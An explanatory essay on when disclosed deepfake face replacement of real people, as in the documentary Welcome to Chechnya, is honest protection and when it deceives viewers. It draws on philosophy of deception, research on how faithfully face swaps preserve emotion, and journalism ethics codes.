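# When disclosed synthetic alteration of real people is honest and when it is deception

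## What makes an altered picture of a person deceptive?

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that artificial intelligence (AI) has made or substantially changed. The best-known kind is the deepfake, realistic synthetic media that appear to show a real or plausible person, object, place or event. One common method is face replacement, in which software puts another face over that of someone on film but keeps the original person's movements and expressions. Similar software imitates voices.

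The word "deepfake" joins "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, to "fake", and it has an ugly history. As Gramigna recounts in *Preserving Anonymity* (2024), it began in 2017 as the nickname of a user of the discussion site Reddit, who posted pornographic videos with the faces of celebrities swapped in. Two years later the security firm Deeptrace found some 15,000 deepfakes on the web, and 96% of them were pornography. The Oxford English Dictionary still gives malicious use as the typical one. Gramigna objects that definitions of this sort confuse a technique with one of its purposes, and points to David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), which used face replacement to hide people whose lives were in danger. The objection is a good one. "Deepfake" is a more useful word with no verdict built into it, and an intent to deceive is then something to establish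 case by case. (European law has a definition of its own, which matters for the duty to label.)

France made a protective alteration, a change that hides who someone is without changing what they say and report. Viewers then see a decoy face, which comes from a consenting volunteer or an AI system. A filmmaker makes a disclosure by telling the audience about the change and, ideally, exactly what changed. A label is a disclosure attached to the material itself, such as an on-screen caption.

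The same software can replace a frightened witness's face with a stranger's or make a president appear to give a surrender speech. Both videos show something that never happened in front of a camera, so the difference between them must lie in what the maker intends and what viewers end up believing.

### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers distinguish lying from deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from a traditional definition, under which a person lies when she states to someone else what she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The lie doesn't have to succeed. A girl who tells her mother she has no homework, knowing that she does, has lied even if her mother doesn't believe her. The statement doesn't have to be false either. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his interrogators to the cemetery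 to look for a comrade he believes is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner lied but didn't deceive anyone about where the comrade was.

On the traditional definition, one person deceives another by intentionally causing her to hold a false belief, knowing or believing it to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "cure", so if no false belief results, there was only an attempt. A person can deceive without saying anything, for example by packing a suitcase where a thief will see it or putting on a police uniform. He can also deceive by telling the truth. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her old boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call a remark like this a palter, and the idea will matter for labels.

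Some philosophers deny that lying requires an intent to deceive. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who cheated and tells the dean he did not, knowing that the dean won't believe him but punishes only students who confess. Carson counts this as a lie because the student vouches for something he knows to be false. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a person can deceive without meaning to, whereas many others use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for both intentional and accidental ones.

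Chisholm and Feehan also hold that deception need not produce a false belief. On their account, stopping someone from acquiring a true belief is enough to deceive her. Critics reply that this leaves her ignorant rather than mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga.

That last dispute matters a lot for pictures of people, and the critics' usage is better here. They count an alteration as deceptive if it supplies or sustains a false belief, but not if it only withholds a true one. Every blurred face on television keeps viewers from knowing who is speaking. If that were deception, all anonymity would be deception, and the word would no longer distinguish an honest broadcaster from a fraud.

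*Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) is the most direct application of this literature to synthetic media. Flattery and Miller focus on honesty, which depends on the maker's conduct and not on its results. On their account, a person acts dishonestly when she intentionally distorts the facts, as she sees them, in a setting she takes to be factual, meaning one where representing the facts is relevant and many people probably expect it. A documentary is plainly such a setting. A superhero film is not, and neither is a clip of the actor Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body, since the mismatch makes the joke obvious.

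Flattery and Miller also count it as a failure of honesty when someone posts a convincing fake for fun, without caring whether anyone takes it as real. That person has no plan to deceive, but they consider the post a visual form of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A good cause doesn't make a distortion honest either. The charity Malaria No More UK released a video of David Beckham appealing for action in nine languages. The message about malaria was true, but Flattery and Miller judge the video partly dishonest because Beckham had spoken only English.

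### Why viewers treat a shot as evidence

All this assumes that people can learn something about the world from a picture. One argument about cameras and another about documentaries support this assumption.

The idea about cameras goes back to the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argued in 1984 that photographs are transparent, meaning that to look at a photograph of a thing is literally to see the thing. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates this view with Looty, a Pekingese that belonged to Queen Victoria. An 1861 oil painting shows Looty as the painter saw her and chose to depict her. On Walton's view, an 1865 photograph lets us see the dog herself across time, much as a telescope lets us see across space. Many philosophers doubt that we literally see the thing, but a milder version from Dan Cavedon-Taylor is enough here. He holds that paintings give us something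 like testimony, which is only as good as the painter's skill and sincerity, while photographs give us something like perception, and we believe what they show unless we have a reason not to.

Two accounts of documentary focus on makers and viewers rather than equipment. In a 1997 essay, Noël Carroll described documentaries as films of presumptive assertion, meaning that the maker intends viewers to take the content as asserted, and viewers recognise that intention and presume it. Carl Plantinga, writing in 2005, thought this put too much weight on what a film says in words. On his account, the maker also vouches for what the film shows. Viewers may rely on its images and sounds in forming beliefs about the subject, and may sometimes take a shot as a fair approximation of how the event looked and sounded.

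There is a serious objection to treating each shot as a claim. If a photograph is a trace, like smoke or a footprint, it is not an assertion. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) describes this as the traditional view, on which a photograph carries natural meaning and we infer the scene from the picture as we infer fire from smoke. The definition of lying also supports the objection, since a statement needs conventional signs, such as words, and a picture works by cause and resemblance. Documentaries are also full of shots that no one offers in support of anything, such as a train crossing a bridge while the narrator talks about unemployment. If that shot were a claim about a particular train on a particular day, every piece of library footage would be a falsehood.

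The objection works against the word "lie", since a doctored shot with no words attached is probably not a lie in the traditional sense. It is much weaker against the charge of deception, which doesn't require a statement. A corrupt police officer who plants drugs in someone's pocket asserts nothing, but he creates false evidence for others to find. One refinement of the traditional definition of deception even requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the victim forms the false belief, and altered footage in a factual programme fits that description closely. The objection does show that we can't tell from the shot alone whether it is deceptive. That depends on what viewers of the programme would reasonably take the shot to be evidence of. The train is evidence of very little, but a face that speaks to camera under the words "a nurse at the hospital" is evidence of a good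 deal.

Fakes can also weaken trust in recordings that no one has altered. Rini argues that recordings serve as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, the knowledge we get from what others tell us. Sometimes a recording corrects false testimony. Richard Nixon denied for months any part in the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, the possibility that a recording exists gives people a reason to be truthful. Rini fears less that viewers will believe fakes than that they will learn to distrust all recordings, which would let someone in Nixon's position dismiss a real tape.

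In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument using Fallis's own comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and brightly banded. Some harmless king snakes have nearly the same bands, and the more of them there are, the less a predator can learn from the bands about whether a snake is venomous. How much information a signal carries depends on how probable the signal is when what it indicates is true, compared with when it is false.

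Suppose there is a 10% chance that a politician made a certain remark, and that a video of the remark would turn up 50% of the time if it was made and 0.1% of the time if it was not. The video is then 500 times likelier if the politician made the remark, and a viewer who sees it should be about 98% sure that the remark was made. If convincing fakes raise the 0.1% to 5%, the ratio drops to ten, and the same video should leave the viewer only about 53% sure.

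*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* contests how much this matters. Signalling systems in nature survive widespread mimicry because signaller and receiver often share an interest, some signals are physically hard to fake, faking can lose the faker more than it gains, and cheats get punished. The paper finds counterparts of these safeguards in photography and concludes that the threat may be negligible. That conclusion was easier to defend in 2022, when a good fake still took effort. The safeguards that depend on faking being difficult or not worthwhile have weakened since. Shared interest and punishment have not obviously weakened, and a broadcaster with a reputation to lose can offer viewers both.

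On either view, a label matters beyond the programme that carries it. An unlabelled decoy face, however kindly meant, makes other unlabelled footage less reliable, and telling viewers that the face is a decoy avoids this.

### Three beliefs about a nurse

One alteration can affect several beliefs at once, so asking only whether a picture is deceptive is too coarse. Flattery and Miller analyse a fictional pornographic deepfake and find that it misrepresents what the woman did, how her body looks, and whether she was filmed, knew about it and agreed to it. For people who speak in factual programmes, the beliefs that matter most are about who the person is, what they said and felt, and whether the picture is a recording.

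Suppose a nurse tells a documentary crew that her hospital falsified the records of patients who died. She will lose her job if her managers recognise her. The crew could broadcast the interview in four versions.

| Version | Who is this? | What did she say and feel? | Is this a recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred face | No belief about her face | True about her words, little about her feelings | True |
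| Decoy face with a label | No belief about her real face, if the label works | True, if the software kept her expressions | True of her words and movements; the label corrects the rest |
| Decoy face, no label | False | True, on the same condition | Partly false |
| Decoy face with a label, plus a sentence she never spoke | No belief about her real face, if the label works | False | False for the added sentence |

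The blur is clearly not deceptive, because viewers can see it and it hides her identity without misleading them about it. But it also hides most of what they could have learned from her face.

The labelled decoy is meant to recover that loss, which creates a risk that the blur did not. Viewers will now see grief or hesitation on screen, and they will be right only as far as the software preserved the nurse's own expressions. If it smooths a grimace into calm, viewers will form a false belief about how she felt, and a caption about her identity won't correct it. Someone who knows the volunteer and misses the caption may also conclude that the volunteer is the nurse.

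Without the caption, the picture misrepresents who the person is. The filmmaker might reply that she meant to protect a source, not to fool the public. Flattery and Miller consider two readings of "intentionally". On the narrow reading, a person distorts a fact intentionally only if she has that very fact in mind, which might excuse the filmmaker. On the reading they prefer, she is also responsible for whatever plainly follows from what she meant to do, if she should have foreseen it and would have gone ahead anyway. That reading seems right, and it makes the unlabelled picture dishonest.

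The deception might still be justified. Flattery and Miller distinguish whether an act is deceptive from whether it is wrong, and cite the families who hid Jews from the Gestapo and lied about it. But the filmmaker would need to show that protecting the woman required hiding the alteration, and usually it doesn't. A hostile manager who reads that the face is a decoy learns only that he can't use it to identify her. Hiding the alteration only adds the risk that he goes looking for the wrong woman, which is not a reason to hide it.

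The invented sentence, by contrast, is deceptive. Suppose the crew adds, in the nurse's synthesised voice, "The director told me to delete the file", under a caption reading "This woman's face has been digitally replaced to protect her identity." The caption is true, but viewers will naturally infer that only the face was replaced. It therefore misleads them as Mary's answer did John, and makes the invented sentence more believable. The sentence would be deceptive even if the director really did give the order, because viewers would believe they were hearing the word of a witness who was there and who answers for what she says, when she never said it. The nurse's permission wouldn't change this. Consent is a separate moral question about what the crew owes her, and even with it, viewers would still be wrong about what she said in the interview.

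So the label doesn't sort the honest versions from the deceptive ones. The blur needs none, and the invented sentence has one.

### What a disclosure has to do

Flattery and Miller set three conditions under which someone who distributes a deepfake with a disclosure is probably honest: she attaches the disclosure, she does so to prevent deception, and she believes it will prevent deception in viewers of sound mind. They write "probably" because they still have some doubt when all three are met. The conditions all concern the distributor, and she can meet them and still be mistaken. She has then been honest, but her viewers have a false belief. The disclosure prevents deception only if viewers notice, understand and believe it, and find enough in it to correct the impression the picture gave them.

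Many disclosures fail because viewers never see them. Flattery and Miller point out that people don't read a disc's packaging, skip the opening credits, leave before the closing ones, and see the material in clips that someone else has cut. Anyone can crop out a small watermark. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a video of a synthetic Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement, and put the disclosure in the last line of the speech. Rini reports that some online commenters seem to have thought the video was real. A filmmaker who can foresee this can't credibly claim to believe that a line in the credits is enough. A caption that stays on screen as long as the decoy face is much harder to miss.

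Viewers also have to understand what the caption refers to. "Some images have been digitally altered" could refer to a colour correction. Flattery and Miller draft a better notice for the film *Rogue One* (2016), in which the dead actor Peter Cushing appears to play a part. Viewers would learn from it that Cushing did not appear in the scene, that Guy Henry performed it, and that the filmmakers put Cushing's likeness over Henry's. The nurse's caption should make equally clear which of the three beliefs it corrects and which it does not.

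Getting viewers to believe a disclosure is harder, because a disclosure is itself testimony and is only as credible as its source. A viewer who distrusts the broadcaster may also distrust the caption, or suspect that the words are synthetic too. Rini notes that corrections of false news rarely spread as far as the original and often persuade fewer people.

A viewer may notice, understand and believe the disclosure and still keep the impression. Rini quotes a request posted to Reddit's deepfake forum for a fake sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov: "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done." Experiments on labels can test whether the poster was right about audiences, but the idea is at least coherent, since a person can accept that a video is false and still feel and judge as though it had shown something real. Viewers told about a decoy face need only give up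 a belief about a stranger's features, but viewers told about the invented sentence must forget an accusation they have just heard in a voice they had reason to trust. A caption that could correct that would have to read "she did not say this", and a filmmaker prepared to write it has no honest reason to keep the sentence in.

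## How does face replacement hide someone and keep their expression?

A labelled decoy face has to hide the witness, and it has to keep her expressions if viewers are to get a true idea of how she felt. The film *Welcome to Chechnya* needed faces that did both. It follows activists who smuggle gay men and women out of Chechnya, a Russian republic whose government has imprisoned and tortured gay people since 2017 and pressed families to carry out honour killings. A young woman the filmmakers call Anya is the daughter of a Chechen official. Her uncle was demanding sex and threatening to tell her father that she was a lesbian if she refused. She expected her father to kill her if he found out.

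### The promise and the failed disguises

The director, David France, promised the people he filmed that "even their own mothers wouldn't recognize them", as he recalls in befores & afters' *How ‘Welcome to Chechnya’ used A.I. and machine learning techniques* (2021). He had no idea how he would do it. VFX Voice's *Unveiling the Truth About the LGBTQ Purge in Welcome to Chechnya* (2021) reports that they gave him a conditional release in return for his agreement to show them the disguised footage and give them final approval.

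France assumed a state might try to get hold of the material. The crew overwrote the camera cards so no one could recover anything from a lost card, kept the files on encrypted drives, and edited on computers that had never been connected to the internet. Footage was delivered to the visual effects team by hand.

The first disguises failed. Artists traced over people and applied filters, which looked good but left them recognisable. Enlarging noses and reshaping heads was worse because it drew attention to the features a mother would know best. A cartoon version had the same fault, since people easily recognise a caricature. Masks either hid too little or, in France's words, "erased the humanity of the person". A disguise had to remove the identifying features rather than distort them.

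### Borrowed faces

Ryan Laney, the visual effects supervisor, settled on replacing each face with a volunteer's. France found most of the volunteers among LGBTQ activists, many of them through Instagram. Laney wanted each volunteer to have temples and cheeks similar to those of the person they were protecting, but the two didn't have to look alike. He explains in fxguide's *Lessons learnt for machine learning VFX* that it is easier to move a jaw than to take 30 pounds off a face.

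The team filmed the volunteers for about a week in a Brooklyn studio, with nine cameras on each. They recreated the lighting of the original scenes in 122 set-ups, including the fluorescent lights of the Burger King where viewers first meet Anya. Thomson reports in *Digital Disguise* that the volunteers moved their faces, blinked, looked around and recited a sentence containing all the mouth shapes of spoken Russian, but didn't act. Laney's English equivalent begins "With tenure, Suzie'd have all the more leisure for yachting".

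Accounts differ on how many people the film disguises. Most give 23, the number Laney told befores & afters, but Thomson gives 22, and Teus Media, the company Laney founded to continue the work, gives 24. According to fxguide, they appear in 480 shots.

### How an autoencoder swaps a face

Laney combined conventional visual effects with an autoencoder, according to The Batch's *Protected By Deepfakes*. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress a picture and then reconstruct it. Its first half, the encoder, turns a picture of a face into a short list of numbers called the code. Its second half, the decoder, draws a picture from the code. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between that drawing and the original.

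A face swap needs one encoder and two decoders. Wilson, Shic and colleagues (2024), in *Towards mitigating uncann(eye)ness in face swaps via gaze-centric loss terms*, trace this design to the first deep-learning face-swapping program, which the Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name shared in 2017. The encoder is E, and the decoders are W for the witness and V for the volunteer. Training adjusts all three until W(E(x)) is close to x for every picture x of the witness, and V(E(y)) is close to y for every picture y of the volunteer. To make the swap, the encoder encodes a picture x of the witness, and the volunteer's decoder produces the result, V(E(x)).

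This works because each decoder draws only one person. The volunteer's decoder can store the shape of her nose in its own settings, so the code only has to describe what changes from one picture to the next, such as the angle of the head, an open mouth or the direction of the light. Since both people share an encoder, a raised eyebrow tends to produce a similar code whoever raises it, and the volunteer's decoder draws her with her eyebrow up. The volunteer doesn't have to copy the witness's performance. In an interview in ISPR's *New documentary highlights positive use of deepfake technology* (2020), Laney compares the volunteer's face to a marionette controlled by the witness's movements.

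The training doesn't guarantee that the network will cleanly separate the person from the expression. Laney told fxguide that if a volunteer is filmed against white but the witness stands in front of something dark, the contrast at the edge of the face is the reverse of what the network learned. The network may then draw the face flipped from left to right. The team therefore put a background like the witness's behind each volunteer. Laney also wrote software to pick, for each shot, the volunteer footage that matched it most closely in head angle, expression and lighting.

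People who make pornographic deepfakes can use the same network. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey of the field, lists both revenge pornography and anonymity in public footage among the uses of face replacement. In the pornography, the victim is the person whose face the decoder draws, because she appears to do something she never did. In France's film, the decoder draws the volunteer's face, so she appears to flee a country she may never have visited. She is a helper rather than a victim because she agreed to it and France tells viewers the face is a disguise.

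### Fitting the face into the shot

The team then had to fit each new face into the original picture, which is called compositing. Software tracked the witness's head to keep the new face on it, but at first this often failed, and France sometimes found a face on a plant. People who turned away from the camera took the most time and money because the software had fewer points to follow. When someone smoked, the network drew the smoke in skin colours, so the team rebuilt the face without smoke and then put the smoke back on top.

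Grainy footage could have misled viewers about what people felt. Filming in Russian airports is illegal, so the crew had used consumer cameras, and the darker shots were full of grain. Laney told VFX Voice that the face swap sometimes turned heavy grain into micro-expressions, tiny facial movements that the witness hadn't made. The team had to remove the grain before swapping the face, then add matching grain back. The whole disguise added nearly a year to post-production, according to MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Identity protection with deepfakes*.

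France found that altering the voices electronically made people "sound like machines", so volunteers from New York's Russian-speaking diaspora re-recorded the dialogue in a studio. Re-recording changes the original more than face replacement does, because Anya's own frown appears on the other woman's face, while any catch in her voice is a volunteer's performance. Viewers still hear the witness's words and, if the volunteer is good, something like her tone.

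### How much of the expression survives?

France worried that viewers would find the faces creepy, so he took test versions to Thalia Wheatley, a psychologist at Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *Lab Helps Film Disguise Persecuted Activists* (2020) reports that more than 100 students saw four versions of a clip: a full replacement, a replacement that kept the witness's own eyes, a cartoon-like face, and the unaltered original. The students consistently judged the full replacement the most natural, and most of them felt that "something seemed off" about the one that kept the real eyes. Wheatley had expected viewers to relate best to that version, since eyes do the most to convey that a face has a mind behind it. Her graduate student Chris Welker suspects it seemed off because the light on the real eyes didn't match the light on the new skin.

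Wheatley's CV (2023) lists the study as a preprint called *Trading faces: Complete AI face doubles avoid the uncanny valley* (2020). Its authors include France and his producer, Alice Henty, who both had a stake in the result. France says the replaced face scored slightly higher than the bare one for empathy, whereas Laney says viewers were more concerned for the person when her face was bare, because she seemed to be at risk. The test is decent evidence that the decoy faces didn't put viewers off, but weaker evidence that viewers read the witnesses' feelings correctly, because a face can look natural and still show the wrong emotion.

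Laney found a more direct check by accident. To replace the face of a child in the film, he made an adult volunteer look younger, and casting problems led him to do this twice, with different women. The two resulting faces looked different but seemed to have exactly the same expression. If the expression had come from the volunteers, it should have differed too. Although this was a single case and Laney was judging his own work by eye, it was the right comparison.

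Laboratory results are mixed. Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024), in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, found that people perceived emotions similarly in deepfakes and real videos. But *Do Deepfakes Adequately Display Emotions?* compared face swaps with the original recordings and found that, although both versions of a frame usually showed the same emotion when both showed any, far more often only one version did. In *Detecting deepfakes through emotion*, software that analyses expressions detected less emotion in face swaps than in the authentic videos, particularly negative emotion. The loss of negative emotion should worry documentary makers most, because their witnesses often express fear or grief. It isn't clear how far these findings apply to a film whose makers spent a year correcting the face swaps.

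Face replacement is particularly weak at reproducing eyes. Wilson and colleagues note that the eyes take up only about 5.6% of the face, but viewers look at them about 40% of the time. If training counts every part of the face equally, errors in the eyes barely affect the score, so the network doesn't learn to draw them well. Wilson and colleagues had 39 people rate how uncanny, or unsettling and not quite human, 20 real and 20 face-swapped videos seemed. On a seven-point scale, the swaps averaged 4.82 and the real videos 2.22.

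Different conditions may explain why this finding seems to contradict the Dartmouth result. These clips came from a research dataset rather than a team polishing each shot, and participants knew that some might be swaps. Wilson and colleagues suggest that swaps may bother people less when they aren't checking for fakes. Part of the weakness can also be fixed, since adding a penalty for errors in gaze direction during training made the drawn eyes more accurate.

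### How France told the audience

The film opens with the words "For their safety, people fleeing for their lives have been digitally disguised." The disguised faces also have soft edges. Laney's team could have made the effect undetectable, but they left a blur under each new face to show that it had been altered. They exaggerated the blur in the first 20 shots to teach viewers what to look for, and Max Anderson, the film's post-production supervisor, cut some dialogue there so that people would watch the faces instead of reading subtitles. In News Sniffer's *Deepfake Technology Enters the Documentary World*, Laney says that the machine sometimes made the faces too convincing, so the team weakened the effect. Most of the Russian activists in the film appear with their own faces, so the blur also shows viewers who is in danger.

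The opening text explains the blur, which viewers might otherwise mistake for a flaw in the picture. Someone who sees only a clip will miss that text, but the blur is in every disguised shot.

France also shows viewers the real face behind a decoy. For much of the film they know one man as Grisha. At a press conference, a woman hands him a microphone and calls him Maksim Lapunov, and his borrowed face dissolves into his real one, his brown eyes turning blue. Lapunov had gone public before the effects work began, so the disguise wasn't keeping him safe. France used it in the earlier scenes to convey the risk Lapunov had been running. The film's opening text doesn't quite explain that use, but the reveal makes it clear.

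Disclosing that a face has been altered may weaken the effect of its expressions. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people photographs of real faces and told them that some were fake. Smiles seemed less positive on the faces they believed to be fake. Viewers of David France's documentary may not discount expressions in the same way, because they know that a real person is moving underneath the altered face.

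The opening text left out some of what the team changed. When France showed the disguised scenes to the people in them, they pointed out a jacket that had been a gift, writing on a shirt and a piece of family jewellery. One man's head shape made him recognizable. The team altered these details and any rooms that might reveal a location. Establishing shots through windows often showed a different country, because France wanted to confuse anyone using the film to find people.

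France says of the technique that "this changes nothing", unlike deepfakes, which change what people say and do. He is right that the film doesn't show anyone giving testimony they didn't give. But a viewer who used the view from a window to work out where a safe house stood would be wrong, and the text mentions only disguised people. The error is small because the exact street has little bearing on the story, but France could have added "and places" to the text without helping the pursuers.

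### From one film to a broadcaster's tool

The BBC's documentary strand Storyville was among the producers of France's film, according to MIT Docubase's *Welcome To Chechnya*, and the BBC soon used the technique again. *Hong Kong's Fight for Freedom* (2022), a two-part series directed by Toby Paton, follows what the BBC calls "four young Hongkongers" through the protests that began in 2019. Laney's company disguised four contributors in about 20 minutes of interviews, a far smaller job than disguising 23 people in streets and airports for France's film. The company describes the series as the first television documentary to use the method. For another film, *Into the Deep*, it added a painterly effect to the soft edges, so viewers can't rely on the same visual signal in every documentary.

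The Dutch broadcaster EO tried face replacement outdoors, where it couldn't control the conditions. Heida reports in *Deepfakes for good* that it worked but involved a trade-off. The more the decoy face differs from the contributor's, the better it hides her, but the less subtle the result. Dangling earrings, hands in front of the face and flashes of light all required expensive manual corrections. Contributors hesitated because they hadn't seen proof that the disguise worked, and crews hesitated because the replacement could begin only after the final edit.

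Heida concludes that new formats, or programmes that call for a gimmick, are better places to experiment than matters of life and death. France's film was a matter of life and death, but his arrangement partly answers the objection. The people he filmed could refuse the result, and he had no plan to distribute the film until the disguise worked. If the disguise had failed, he would have lost the film, but no broadcast would have exposed anyone. It would be much harder to offer people the same protection on a news programme with a fixed slot.

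The BBC commissioned an outside company to make the faces for its film about Alcoholics Anonymous (Partnership on AI, 2024), but has since built its own tool. The tool replaces a contributor's face with that of a consenting actor (Sock, 2025, *Safer, smarter storytelling with AI*). The BBC used it in *Matched with a Predator*, a January 2025 programme about a man who preyed on women he met through the dating app Tinder. BBC News' *Nine missed chances to stop Tinder predator* covers the same case, including women who had tried to report him to the police. The programme's caption, in the corner of the picture, reads "AI-disguised face and voice". It is better than the text at the start of France's film because it appears alongside the altered face and mentions the voice.

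Sock says the tool preserves "every expression, emotion, and nuance". Given the laboratory results, "every" is a lot to promise.

Newer methods give producers more direct control over the choice Heida describes. *Face Anonymization Made Simple (2024)* presents a system that uses diffusion, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. The system reverses a face's most distinctive features while keeping the expression, pose, gaze and background, and a single setting controls how much the new face differs from the original.

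### What can still identify someone

A replaced face should protect better than a blurred one. A blur may leave enough of the original features for a machine to use, and Tech Policy Press' *AI can rebuild blurred faces. So how do we protect people now?* warns that current models are good at producing a plausible face from what remains. A full replacement uses someone else's features. For an interview with a rape survivor, the Canadian programme *W5* instead blended her face with a synthetic one. CP24's *The face isn't real, but her story is* (2025) states that no one can use AI to unmask her. That may well be true, but a blend contains some of the real face, so the claim needs more testing than it would for a full replacement.

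Even a perfect decoy covers only the face. Friends may still recognise a person by her build, hands or voice, and the software is designed to keep the way she moves her face. Laney remarks that people show their feelings more through the motion of the face than through its shape. If some of that motion is unique to her, a decoy that conveys her feelings faithfully may also help her family recognise her.

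The details of her story can also identify her. BBC News calls one of the Tinder predator's victims Lisa to protect her privacy, but it also gives the exact sum she paid him, what it was for and the year she tried to report him. A stranger couldn't identify her from those details, but anyone she confided in would know who she was. Similarly, a hospital manager who hears a nurse describe one patient's falsified file may recognize the nurse without seeing her face. Producers can change her jacket without affecting her testimony, but changing the patient or the date to protect her alters what she reported. They have to leave such details out or tell viewers that they changed them.

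The files used to make the broadcast can also expose the witness. Raw interviews show her real face, so leaking them would undo the disguise. A two-decoder network adds another risk, because training it produces a decoder that draws her face. Someone who stole the trained network could feed it the decoy face from the finished film and get back an approximation of hers. The BBC runs its tool entirely offline and erases sensitive data after processing. With a two-decoder network, the trained model has to be erased as well as the footage.

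## What do journalism ethics codes allow?

Journalism ethics codes require broadcasters not to mislead viewers with altered pictures and to protect people who take a risk by talking to them. These duties seem to conflict when a witness has to stay hidden, because broadcasters have long protected witnesses by blurring their faces, and a blur is itself an alteration. A ban on every alteration would therefore contradict the duty to protect witnesses. If the codes ban only some alterations, the reason for allowing the others should also determine whether a labelled decoy face is acceptable.

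### The rules

The best-known American code belongs to the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), which adopted its first one in 1926. Members approved a revision in 2026 with 93% in favour, according to Editor and Publisher's *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*. The code keeps its four main principles, which tell journalists to find and publish the truth ("Seek Truth and Report It"), limit the harm they cause ("Minimize Harm"), stay independent, and answer openly for their work. The revision covers AI and machine-generated content, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The code is voluntary guidance that SPJ doesn't enforce.

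New technology has prompted SPJ to revise its code before. Kevin Smith, an ethics committee member, worked on the two previous revisions. In Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America’s Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (2026), he traces them partly to infomercials featuring journalists in the 1990s and to social media in the 2010s. Yet the committee left the term "AI" out of the draft it published in August 2026 because it didn't want the code to date too quickly, according to CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026).

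The draft instead has a more general rule that technology doesn't excuse inaccuracy or unfairness, and that journalists are responsible for their work whatever tools they use. The rule also appears in ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). Under this rule, a producer couldn't blame the software if it turned a witness's grimace into a smile, but the rule doesn't settle whether the producer may replace the witness's face at all.

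The *SPJ Code of Ethics* of 2014, the previous version of the Society of Professional Journalists' code, has more specific rules on pictures and sources. Journalists must never deliberately distort facts or context, including visual information, and must clearly label illustrations and re-enactments. They should grant anonymity only to sources who may face danger, retribution or other harm and who have information that no one else can supply, and they should explain why they granted it.

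The ethics code of the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American body for visual journalists, requires photographers to represent their subjects accurately and resist staged photo opportunities. iMediaEthics' *NPPA Ethics Code leads the way in the Photoshop jungle* quotes the clause that matters most for face replacement, which forbids manipulating images, or adding or altering sound, "in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects".

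A group of organisations and individuals wrote the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Statement of Principles* in response to photorealistic AI images. It bars journalists from publishing misleading alterations, passing off staged events as spontaneous, or presenting synthetic images as photographs. Anyone who departs from these principles must explain the departure in a caption, credit or icon.

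In Britain, the BBC's Editorial Guidelines govern everything it broadcasts or publishes. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the version that took effect in 2025 bars the BBC from "knowingly and materially" misleading audiences through AI. The BBC must be transparent about any use of AI, and producers may find it helpful to explain how and why they used it. British newspapers and magazines that belong to the regulator IPSO follow the Editors' Code of Practice. Steigenberger, IPSO's standards policy officer, writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the code applies to all published content, whatever tools a journalist used.

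| Code | Who follows it | Altered or staged pictures | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPJ | Journalists who choose to | No deliberate distortion; label re-enactments (2014 version) | Journalists are responsible whatever the tool (2026 draft) |
| NPPA | Visual journalists and their managers | No change to image or sound that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects | Same rule, which doesn't depend on the tool |
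| *Statement of Principles* | Organisations and individuals who agreed to it | No misleading alterations; no staged event shown as spontaneous | No synthetic image presented as a photograph |
| BBC | Everyone who makes BBC content | Thorough blurring acceptable for anonymity (guidelines before 2025) | No knowing and material misleading; tell the audience |
| Editors' Code | Publications under IPSO | Take care not to publish inaccurate material | Same rule, whatever the tool |

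None of these rules mentions decoy faces, so editors have to interpret the rules themselves. *Balancing Truth and Compassion*, a study of codes including those of SPJ, the NPPA, Reuters and the Associated Press, finds that the codes are open to interpretation, which often leads to conflicts in high-stakes situations. For example, the BBC has used decoy faces, but the Canadian broadcaster CBC News has refused to.

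### Why a blur is acceptable

The BBC's earlier guidelines treated some alterations as compatible with accuracy. They allowed footage of people who wanted to remain anonymous if producers thoroughly blurred or obscured their faces and hair, and they recommended blurring over pixelation because people can reverse pixelation. The BBC quotes this rule in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drawn up a framework for responsible synthetic media.

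Ranking "Minimize Harm" above "Seek Truth and Report It" would allow far too much deception. It would treat a blur as a small deception justified by the witness's safety. But if danger to a source excused misleading viewers, a producer could also leave a decoy face unlabelled, give a nurse who exposed her hospital a false job title, and say the hospital was in another city. Each change might make her safer, but together they would make most of the story's details false.

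The NPPA clause forbids only manipulation that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects. Similarly, the *Statement of Principles* rejects alterations "that mislead the public". A visible blur doesn't mislead viewers or misrepresent the subject, so a journalist can use one to protect someone's identity and still be honest.

The same explanation fits the rules on staged scenes. A crime programme can hire actors to re-enact a robbery as long as viewers know they are watching actors. A news photographer who asks a crowd to repeat its cheer, then publishes the picture as the original moment, misleads readers about what they are looking at, even though he has altered no pixels.

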